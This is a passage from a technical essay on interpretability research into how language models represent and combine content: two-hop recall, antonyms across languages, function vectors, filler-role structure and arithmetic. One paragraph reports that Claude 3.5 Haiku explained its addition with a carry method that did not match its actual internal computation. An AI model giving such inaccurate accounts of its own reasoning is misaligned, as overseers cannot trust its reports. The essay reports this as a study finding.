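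Recall should count as inference only if the model holds an intermediate premise from which the answer follows, and replacing that premise changes the answer accordingly. If it were enough for one vector to lead to another, every layer would count as an inference. The prompt about the Eiffel Tower doesn't require an intermediate premise, because the model can go straight from the name to the city. Swapping the tower for the Colosseum should produce "Rome" whether the model infers the city or looks up an association, so the result can't be used to distinguish the two.

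## Answering a question that takes two steps

Unlike the prompt about the Eiffel Tower, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires an intermediate step, identifying the state as Texas. Lindsey and colleagues looked for activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent Texas and that they could swap for another state's. To find them, they drew an attribution graph, which maps the features that contributed to one answer on one prompt and how strongly those features affected each other.

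### How an attribution graph works

The method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in full, begins with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out. Its features can therefore stand in for the layer's neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and every later one. At layer ℓ,

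a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, a(ℓ) lists how active each feature is, and ŷ(ℓ) is the estimate of the MLP layer's output. JumpReLU sets numbers below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to make the estimate accurate while keeping few features active. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and on average about 235 are active at each token. Its reconstruction error is still about 22 per cent.

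Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for every prompt they study. At each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. They also hold the attention weights and the normalization at their values from the original forward pass. The corrected model gives exactly the original output, but it would do so even if the transcoder captured very little, because the error terms make up the difference.

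With attention and normalization held fixed, features affect each other linearly. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from what s writes to what t reads, along the residual stream or through attention heads. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a strength of 0.5, so the edge is 1.5. If a "state" feature contributes 0.2 and an error term 0.3, the total input to "Texas" is 2. The feature is active if that exceeds its threshold.

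Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers can't trace the computation further back where these terms dominate. In one example, Haiku refused a garbled request to write malware. Almost all the nodes at the garbled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't find out where the refusal came from.

The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a program prunes it. The program ignores the signs of the edges and rescales them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. If "Dallas" supplies 0.75 of the input to "Texas" and "Texas" supplies 0.4 of the input to the output "Austin", that path has a strength of 0.3. With the rescaled edges in a matrix A, the strengths of all paths between all pairs of nodes are

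B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, typically a tenth of all the nodes. The researchers then group related features by hand.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, since the replacement may reach the same output in a different way. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in the original and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They compute the changed MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, hold them fixed, and let the later layers run. Direct effects within the held layers agree with the graph almost automatically, so the later effects are the informative ones, especially the effect on the model's answer. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing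 the first feature. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers downstream.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the concept of a capital, including one that also responds to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province. Other features respond to Texas-related contexts without being specific to Dallas or Austin. They distinguished these from features that push the model towards a particular output. They labelled one of those "say Austin" because its main effect on this prompt is to promote that word, although it is also active on landmarks in central Texas.

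In the graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, and "state" contributes some of the activation. The "capital" features activate a group called "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. "Texas" and "say a capital" together raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin". A shortcut edge also runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas".

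The researchers tested each group by inhibiting it, which meant setting its activations to minus two times their original values. Normally, Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98 per cent. With "Dallas" inhibited, the "Texas" features stopped activating, and the model's top answers were Albany and Sacramento, the capitals of New York and California. With "say a capital" inhibited, the top answer was "Texas". Inhibiting "state" only lowered the probability of "Austin" to 91 per cent.

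For the swaps, the researchers ran similar prompts about other places, such as "the state containing Oakland", and noted which features took the place of "Texas". They then inhibited "Texas" on the Dallas prompt and activated those features instead, as Lindsey and colleagues report:

| Features that replaced "Texas" | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
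| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The swap results are what we would expect if the model held "the state is Texas" as a premise and drew a conclusion from it. A memorized sentence about Dallas wouldn't produce "Constantinople". But the swaps don't measure how much the shortcut normally contributes, because setting "Texas" to a negative value pushes against "Austin" more strongly than removing "Texas" would, and this could also cancel whatever the shortcut adds.

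It is less certain that the content stays the same from one computation to another. All five swaps ask for a capital, so they don't show whether the same features would lead to "Houston" in a question about the largest city. Swapping in places that aren't US states also took four times the strength, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into this circuit. Inhibiting "say a capital" gives better evidence, because the model still had Texas available and, without the push towards capitals, answered with the state itself.

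The "Texas" group is also partly the researchers' creation. They grouped features that represent different things related to Texas because those features played the same role on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues warn that different members of such a group may be active on different prompts. When they collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve. If Texas works the same way, a question about its largest city might use an overlapping but different set of features, and the label "Texas" would refer to a family of internal states.

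Arora and colleagues found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without using a transcoder, so the Texas step is probably not an artefact of using one. Their method selected 257 MLP neurons on a question about Dallas. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions by hand, and these fell into the same six groups as in Haiku. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model answer with the capitals of other states. Suppressing any group except "state" changed the top answer, much as in Haiku. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

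The chain leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, though. A follow-up by the same researchers, *ADAG* (2026), groups and describes the neurons automatically. Some of the groups work against the answer. One suppresses the names of particular capitals, such as Sacramento and Montgomery, on questions that ask for a capital.

### Why attention goes where it does

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. One major reason the method fails is that the graph takes the attention weights from the original forward pass as given. It therefore shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended where it did. The interventions hold the same weights fixed, so they can't show this either.

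For example, Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph contains an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but this edge doesn't explain how the model found the right word to copy.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method in July 2025. If the vector at each position is a sum of features, the match between a head's query and key splits into one term for every pair of features:

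score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W uⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the strength and direction of a feature at the attending position, bⱼ and uⱼ are those of a feature at the position it might attend to, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The largest terms show which pairs of features led the head to attend there. The researchers also compute how much each head contributes to each edge to find which heads to examine.

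In the "Sally" example, the relevant heads combined a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where those heads computed their attention scores. The model then stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

In the extension, Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They found no clear evidence that it first worked out the colour of bananas and then compared it with "yellow". Some heads attended strongly to "banana" when the stated colour matched it, and others did so when the colour didn't match. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The model seems to check whether two things go together without first deriving the correct answer, so an intermediate step that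 seems natural to people may not exist in the model.

The method explains scores better than it explains attention itself. How much a head attends to a word also depends on the scores of the other words, so a head may attend to one word mainly because the others had low scores. Researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the signals that direct attention on the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. Near the end, the MLP in layer 17 adds a feature at "is" that makes a head in layer 18 attend to geographic associations at "Dallas". Geva and colleagues found that models extract a single fact in a similar way. But Texas and Austin are both geographic associations of Dallas, so knowing where the head attends isn't enough to determine which one it retrieves.

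### Right answers by shortcut

A model can skip a step even if it hasn't memorized the whole sentence. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of shortcut. A model may answer "Austin" because that word often occurs near "Dallas", regardless of the question, or it may give an answer that often occurs with the wording of the relation, regardless of the city. Deleting part of the question reveals both shortcuts. For example, a model that still answers correctly when the city is missing can't have inferred the answer from the city.

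According to *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024), Mistral-7B solved over 44 per cent of a set of two-step questions by shortcut. When models took a shortcut, they usually recalled only the second fact, much like recalling that Austin is the capital of Texas without recalling that Dallas is in Texas. The share of shortcuts fell to nearly zero when the models wrote out their reasoning.

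*Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests that silent two-step reasoning is also slow to develop. Its researchers trained models of various designs and tested whether they could give a person's year of birth by way of another person, without naming the intermediate person. Every model was at least 99 per cent accurate on the corresponding one-step question. On the two-step version, only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 per cent. They lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. A single clear case like Dallas is therefore weak evidence of how regularly models reason this way.

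### When the second step comes too late

A model may also store both facts and fail to combine them. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied why this happens in six models, using questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The answer is Yoko Ono, reached through John Lennon, whom they call the bridge entity. They discarded questions that a model could still answer with "Imagine" or "the performer of" removed.

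To find out what a vector contained, the researchers inserted it in place of the final name in an unrelated prompt that lists names with short descriptions. If the model then described John Lennon, they counted him as present in the vector. By this test, the vector at "Imagine" contained the bridge entity in 41 to 78 per cent of cases. When the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at "Imagine" in layer 8 on average, and the final answer appeared at the last word around layer 17.

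This order may explain why some answers are wrong. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later when the answer was wrong, and in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. In LLaMA 3 8B, it appeared at layer 8.9 on average for correct answers and 11.9 for wrong ones.

Biran and colleagues then took questions where a model answered each step correctly on its own but got the combination wrong. They copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and let the forward pass continue, so the layers in between processed it a second time. This produced the right answer in 32 to 66 per cent of cases. These figures are a best case, because a question counted as solved if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, so some of the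 successes may be luck.

The experiment bears on whether different computations can use the same content unchanged. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) proposes another explanation for such failures. A model that learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" learns to output "Hay", but to answer where Russ's spouse was born, it must use Hay as the input to another lookup. A vector suited to outputting "Hay" may not suit that lookup. If so, the model would have two states for Hay, one for each use. The copied vectors are some evidence against this as a general explanation, since earlier layers could often use what later layers had produced. But the earlier layers might have converted the vectors into another form first.

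Models trained specifically on multi-step questions carry out the steps in a clearer order. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) tests questions with up to four steps, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of" a given person. Interventions showed that the answer depended on each intermediate person, and that the model carried out earlier steps in shallower layers and later steps in deeper ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise places the transition between two steps at layer 5 of its model. By that layer, the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first step, is highly probable at the position of the first relation. In later layers, the final answer becomes more probable at the position of the second.

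The steps are less clearly ordered in general models. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the final answer often becomes readable at the last word no later than the bridge entity becomes readable at the subject. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer consistently appeared before the first intermediate one. Biran and colleagues' figures show a similar reversal in three of their four LLaMA models, where the answer became readable at the last word, on average, about one to five layers before the bridge entity did there.

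A conclusion can't depend on a premise the model hasn't computed yet, so these results are evidence against a simple sequence of steps. They don't rule out inference, because a method for reading vectors may miss a premise the model already uses. The model might also form a rough guess at the answer by association while it works through the steps, as the shortcut beside the Texas path suggests.

### Inferring that the rules have changed

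In the Dallas case, the facts are in the model's weights. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, June 2026) instead examines a conclusion that a model must draw from the text in its prompt. The model sees one of four invented words, such as "baf" or "teq", answers "left" or "right", and is then told whether it has earned money. The task has two hidden contexts, which switch without warning, and every answer that is correct in one is wrong in the other.

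After a switch, the model gets its first answer wrong. If it infers from this that the context has changed, it should also reverse its response to the next word, even though it hasn't yet seen that word in the new context. A model that learns each word separately would have to get each one wrong before reversing its response. Zeng and Wang classified a session as containing inference if accuracy on the first word after the initial mistake was above chance.

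They then trained linear probes on activations from open Llama and Qwen models, taken just before each response. One set identified the word and another identified the hidden context. To test whether the context had the same direction for every word, they also trained probes on one pair of words and tested them on the other pair. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Probe | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
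|---|---|---|
| Which word | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Which context | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Which context, tested on other words | 0.754 | 0.850 |

The model encoded the word almost identically whether or not it drew the inference. When it did, the context became easier to read and its direction became more consistent across words, mostly in the higher layers. Inference seems to leave the word's encoding stable and act on something separate.

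However, larger models inferred the switch more often, and the context was also easier to read in them, so model size may explain some of the difference. In sessions without inference, probes could still identify the context about 90 per cent of the time before the new word appeared. The models apparently had the information but failed to apply it, which is another case where a model doesn't use content that probes can read.

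Training provides some causal evidence. Zeng and Wang trained the models to make the directions for context, response and outcome more consistent, without training them to predict the task's text. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 43.2 per cent. Training only the higher layers this way raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, compared with a statistically insignificant 5 for the lower layers. But training changes many weights at once, so a more direct test would be to swap only the context in an activation and check whether the responses to all four words reverse. Steele and colleagues used a similar swap to switch a model between a belief and reality.

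The stable part is also only the word's identity, which is less than its meaning. We would expect a probe to identify "baf", since the word has just appeared in the prompt. An inferential role theorist would say that "baf" means the response it requires in this game, and that response reverses whenever the context does. The word's role therefore depends on what the model infers about the context.

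Texas is a better candidate for a stable meaning, but the prompt doesn't supply it. The model has to infer Texas from "Dallas" before it can reach "Austin", so the same internal state is the output of the first step and the input to the second. We can still separate that state from each step, as long as the second step can use it in the form the first step produces. The swaps suggest that the second step can do this when the question is about a capital.

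## Asking for an opposite in English, French and Chinese

The swaps on the Dallas prompt changed the state, but the task was always to name a capital. Testing whether different operations can use the same content also requires changing the operation while keeping the content fixed. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a simpler prompt, 'The opposite of "small" is "', and its French and Chinese translations. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the three prompts with "large", "grand" and 大 (big).

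### Three parts and their replacements

The attribution graphs for the three prompts have much the same structure. At the word for "small", early features represent its connection with size. At the end of the prompt, features in the middle layers represent the operation of finding an opposite. Together these activate "say large" features, which are not specific to any language. Other features track the language, such as one for an opening quotation mark in French text, and promote the word for "large" in that language.

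The researchers replaced the operation, the operand (the word it applies to) and the language one at a time. Lindsey and colleagues give these answers:

| Replacement | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | large | grand | 大 (big) |
| "Antonym" with "synonym" | little | minuscule | a word for "tiny" |
| "Small" with "hot" | cold | froid (cold) | a word for "cold" |
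| Language | 大 (to Chinese) | big (to English) | grand (to French) |

The "synonym" and "hot" features came from English prompts, but they also changed the French and Chinese answers, which stayed in the right language. This would be hard to explain if the model stored opposites separately for each language.

The first replacement is the kind that was missing from the Dallas case. The features for "small" stayed the same, and the model answered "large" with the "antonym" features active and "little" with the "synonym" features active. However, the researchers had to activate the "synonym" features at six times their normal strength, and "little" overtook "large" only at about four times. "Little" is also so close to "small" that suppressing the "antonym" features may have helped produce that answer. An operation whose answer is less like "small" would be a stronger test.

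The second replacement needed only 1.5 times the normal strength. Haiku has many features that respond to the words "small" and "hot", but the researchers chose the ones that most influenced the answer. These seem to represent that "small" is about size and "hot" is about temperature. They probably represent a little more than that, because if the "hot" features represented only temperature, and the model still took "the low end of the scale" from what was left of "small", the opposite should have been "hot".

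### How much the languages share

The groups the researchers labelled multilingual contain 27 features, 20 of which were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning, so the model relied on overlapping but different sets of features in the three languages. On three other questions, about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the symbol for gold, shared features made up 0.8 to 2.6 per cent of the nodes but carried 10 to 58 per cent of the paths to the answer.

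To measure overlap more broadly, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If a paragraph activates 400 features in English and 400 in French, with 160 in common, the overlap is 160/640, or 0.25. They used unrelated paragraphs as the baseline.

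The overlap was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model with 18 layers, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model. Some of that difference could come from the transcoders, since researchers have to train a separate one for each model.

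The overlap also increases with the length of the text, which might only mean that longer texts activate more irrelevant features. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, checked this by comparing the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with their French translations. The last sentences shared more features with their translations than the first sentences did. When the paragraphs were unrelated, the last sentences shared fewer features than the first, so the model seems to build a more specific shared representation as it processes more text.

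English still has a special status in Haiku. The multilingual "say large" features promote the English word "large" more directly than its equivalents in other languages, which depend more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output of a multilingual representation.

Earlier research had suggested that models might translate everything into English first. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English. They gave it French words with their Chinese translations, ending with "fleur" and a blank for its translation. They then used a method called the logit lens to convert the vectors from earlier layers into scores for tokens, as Geva and colleagues did. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese answer nor its English equivalent had any noticeable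 probability. The English word "flower" then became likely, and the probability of the Chinese word rose sharply only in the last five layers.

Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers work in a "concept space" that is closer to English than to other languages. They did not conclude that the model translates into English. The logit lens can't easily distinguish these two explanations, because it always returns tokens. If a vector stood for flowers without belonging to any language, the lens would still show it as a word, and in a model trained mostly on English that word would probably be English.

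*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares models with different training languages. It proposes that inputs with the same meaning have more similar vectors than unrelated inputs, even across languages, and that those vectors are close to words in the model's dominant language. On 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, translations had more similar vectors than unrelated sentences, mainly in the middle layers. The dominant language depended on the training data. Baichuan-2, trained mainly on Chinese, had intermediate vectors closer to Chinese even for English input. BLOOM, whose training languages were more balanced, had no clear intermediate language, and the tokens nearest its intermediate vectors were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. Translations still had similar vectors in BLOOM, so a model can have a shared space that doesn't resemble any one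 language.

Later studies support this. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and found the same kind of shared space in models that had seen no English. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) finds features that respond to grammatical concepts across many unrelated languages, and suggests that the common language inside a model consists of concepts rather than English words. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* examines a failure in which models switch languages mid-response. It attributes multilingual writing to two interacting processes, one that maintains the language and one that represents the meaning.

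Even if a model uses the same concepts in several languages, it may not perform equally well in all of them. Sun, Huang and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Language Gap* that a model may answer a multi-step question in English and fail on the same question in another language.

### An operation stored as a vector

Researchers can read the operation of finding an opposite from the model's activations, remove it and put another in its place, just as they can with "small". This complicates the natural habit of treating the features for "small" as the meaning and finding the opposite as the computation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the antonym features are an example of what other researchers call a function vector.

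Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such vectors from prompts that demonstrate a task. A prompt for antonyms might list "hot: cold" and "wet: dry" and then end with "big:". They proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the model on many prompts for one task and averaged the output of each attention head at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in other prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated anything. They replaced one head's output with its average from the first step and measured how much more probable the right answer became.
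3. They chose the heads with the largest effects across many tasks. In GPT-J, these were 10 of the 448 heads.
4. They added up the average outputs of these heads for the task.

If ā is a head's average output on task t, the function vector is

v(t) = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

Todd and colleagues then added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. On six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and past tenses, GPT-J's average accuracy without any examples rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures cover only words that the model answered correctly when given ten examples.

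The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. With it, GPT-J continued "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x in 67.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without it. Even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the model gave the opposite in 52.7 per cent of cases, up from 2.4 per cent.

The vector can't perform the task by itself. If adding it to the vector for "hot" gave the vector for "cold", and adding it to "cold" gave "hot", then adding it twice would change nothing, which is possible only if the vector is zero. Todd and colleagues also found that function vectors have almost no effect when added in the last layers, presumably because too few layers remain to carry out the task. They compare the vectors to references to functions in a computer program. A program can store a function's name or pass it along, but the function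 runs only when the program calls it.

On this account, the vector represents an operation and the weights perform it. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, a forum post, describes attention heads whose weights map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south", so heads like these might perform the operation. We don't know whether Haiku uses them. In its graph, the antonym features seem to change where attention heads attend, but the method holds attention fixed, so the graph leaves out how the model gets from "small" and "opposite" to "large", the step we would most like to understand.

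As with Texas and "say Austin", the vector might represent the concept of an opposite or the instruction "give the opposite now". The result with "synonym" favours the instruction, since the concept alone shouldn't make the model finish that sentence with an antonym. Haiku's antonym features also seem to represent the instruction, because they become active just before the model predicts an opposite, and separate features respond to the word "opposite" in each language. Researchers could test this by checking whether the antonym features are also active in a sentence like "Opposites attract", which doesn't ask for an opposite.

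An inferential role theorist might not see much difference between the meaning of "opposite" and the computation of opposites, because someone who readily goes from "small" to "large" and from "hot" to "cold" understands most of what "opposite" means. On a referential theory, "the opposite of" can refer to a function that pairs words, much as "Texas" refers to a state. Both theories allow an operation to be the content of a representation. The distinction between meaning and computation is therefore between a vector that specifies an operation and the process that carries it out, not between things and operations.

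### Words and the roles they fill

A vector for an operation and a vector for a word still don't specify how the two fit together. For "seven minus four", a model also needs to know which number to subtract. Zhang and McCoy's method of multiplying items, known as fillers, by their roles solves this problem in the same way it solves the problem of word order.

The multiplication is a tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Let "cats" be (2, 1), "dogs" (1, 3), "subject" (1, 0) and "object" (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the calculation for "cats chase dogs" is:

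| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| "cats" as subject | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "dogs" as object | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Sum | 2, 1 | 1, 3 |

"Dogs chase cats" gives the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1) instead, so the word order is preserved. Taking the dot product of each row with (1, 0) recovers the subject. For "cats chase dogs", this gives (2, 1), the vector for "cats".

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks develop this structure without anyone building it in. Their method, DISCOVER, approximates a network's vector with

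E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where f and r are the filler and role vectors, ⊗ is the tensor product, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. The researchers first decide which fillers and roles each input contains. They then train the vectors, W and b to make E as close as possible to the network's own vector. Finally, they put E in place of that vector and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right output.

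They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the networks were right at least 97 per cent of the time on average with the substitute vectors. Giving every letter the same role, which discards the order, worked badly for these networks. It worked well for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, which don't need the original order, so the method doesn't find order in every network.

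The main test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short programs and three ways of rewriting English sentences. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for the input with approximations at every layer, except for wording that was the same in every prompt. The best approximation treated each token's vector as containing that token and all earlier ones, with roles suited to the task, such as "adjective of the object". With it, the model's accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks.

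They also edited parts of the real vectors. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the product of "polite" and its role as the object's adjective, and added the product of "polite" and the role of the subject's adjective. The model then answered as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists." Edits that changed the tense worked 98 per cent of the time, and the average across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3 per cent. Editing the vector at a word was usually enough to change that word, but changing a role required editing the vectors at other words too.

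One of the edits is relevant to function vectors. The programs defined two list operations, named "change" and "alter", and then called one of them. Replacing the filler for the name made the model apply the other operation in 95 per cent of cases. Here an operation and the list it applies to are both fillers, and only their roles distinguish them.

A network could still have memorized "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out of DISCOVER's training and then approximated inputs that contained them. If the network had no general way of combining fillers with roles, one could only guess how to place the leftover items, and a guess with three items would be right one time in six. DISCOVER did clearly better than chance for nearly all the networks, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

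This makes it harder to tell whether different computations use the same content unchanged. In the example above, "cats" as subject is the list (2, 0, 1, 0) and "cats" as object is (0, 2, 0, 1). Both contain the same filler vector, and a single rule relates them. But they are at right angles, so a probe for one wouldn't detect the other, and a researcher might conclude that the model has two separate states for cats. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* found something similar in a model that plays Othello, where the separate probes for the squares of the board could be built from one set of vectors for squares and another for colours. A new direction for each use therefore doesn't show that the content is new, provided that the same rule also predicts directions nobody has fitted.

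The substitutions are limited as evidence because the researchers build E from the correct words and roles, so it can supply information that the model's own vector has lost. In one experiment, they trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's vector at the full stop. The decoder was right 71 per cent of the time with the real vectors and 96 per cent with the approximations. McCoy and colleagues think this is because the model has the symbolic structure in a noisy form, which DISCOVER cleans up. That may be so, but the approximations were also built from the right answer. The edits are better evidence because they leave most of the model's own vector in place.

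The researchers also have to choose the roles, and a good fit doesn't show that the model uses exactly those roles, because roles that count positions from both ends can reproduce roles that count from one end. In GPT-OSS, they examined only short inputs with known structures, and the fillers were words, so the results concern how a model arranges words more than how it represents their meanings. DISCOVER describes only the finished vectors. Transformers don't normally compute tensor products, and McCoy and colleagues leave open how the layers produce this structure and how later layers use it.

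## Adding two numbers and counting characters in a line

A vector for "Texas" could point in almost any direction, as long as later steps read from that direction. For numbers, however, the model can use the angles and distances between vectors to do part of the arithmetic, which makes a number's representation harder to distinguish from the calculation.

### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. To learn what each feature responds to, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The attribution graph contains two main paths that run in parallel:

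- **Approximate size:** a feature for adding something near 57 activates one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. This activates "the sum is near 92".
- **Last digit:** features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. This activates "the sum ends in 5".

Neither path alone gives the answer, but together they identify 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. The researchers call the features in the middle of each path "lookup table" features because they work like entries in a memorized addition table.

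The model needs such a middle step because no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Before the nonlinear function, a feature's input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5, because the inputs for the first two sums have the same total as the inputs for the other two.

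When the researchers suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, so only the last digit changed. Suppressing the feature for a second number ending in 9 gave 91, which is harder to explain.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation did not match the graph for its answer in that conversation, which contained the same kinds of features as before. Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but has to find its own way of doing the arithmetic.

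The last-digit feature is also active in texts that aren't about arithmetic. One cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. In the prompt "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9", but they also activate features that use 9 as a step towards 27.

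These are good examples of reuse, but the model is reusing a piece of addition. We can hardly describe the content of "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" without mentioning addition.

### Adding by rotation

The vectors for the numbers themselves might be easier to separate from addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied them in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98 per cent of the same 10,000 sums correctly. They propose that a model's vector for a number a is approximately a fixed matrix multiplied by nine numbers. One of these is a itself. The others are four pairs,

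cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

with T equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair places the number on a circle that starts again after T numbers. A circle combined with a steady movement in another direction makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalized helix.

On each circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. With a period of 10, every unit is worth 36 degrees. For 36 + 59, leaving out full turns, the angles are:

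| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | ends in 95 |

The last circle would be enough for any sum below 100 if the angles were exact, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error would change the answer. On the circle with a period of 10, they are 36 degrees apart. Like Haiku's two paths, one part of this combination gives the approximate size and another gives the last digit. Noise can also cause errors in longer sums. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes a model of ten-digit addition in which answers tend to be off by one because noise pushes a carry signal across a digit boundary.

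A network holds the cosines and sines rather than the angles, so it can't just add them. It could use the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

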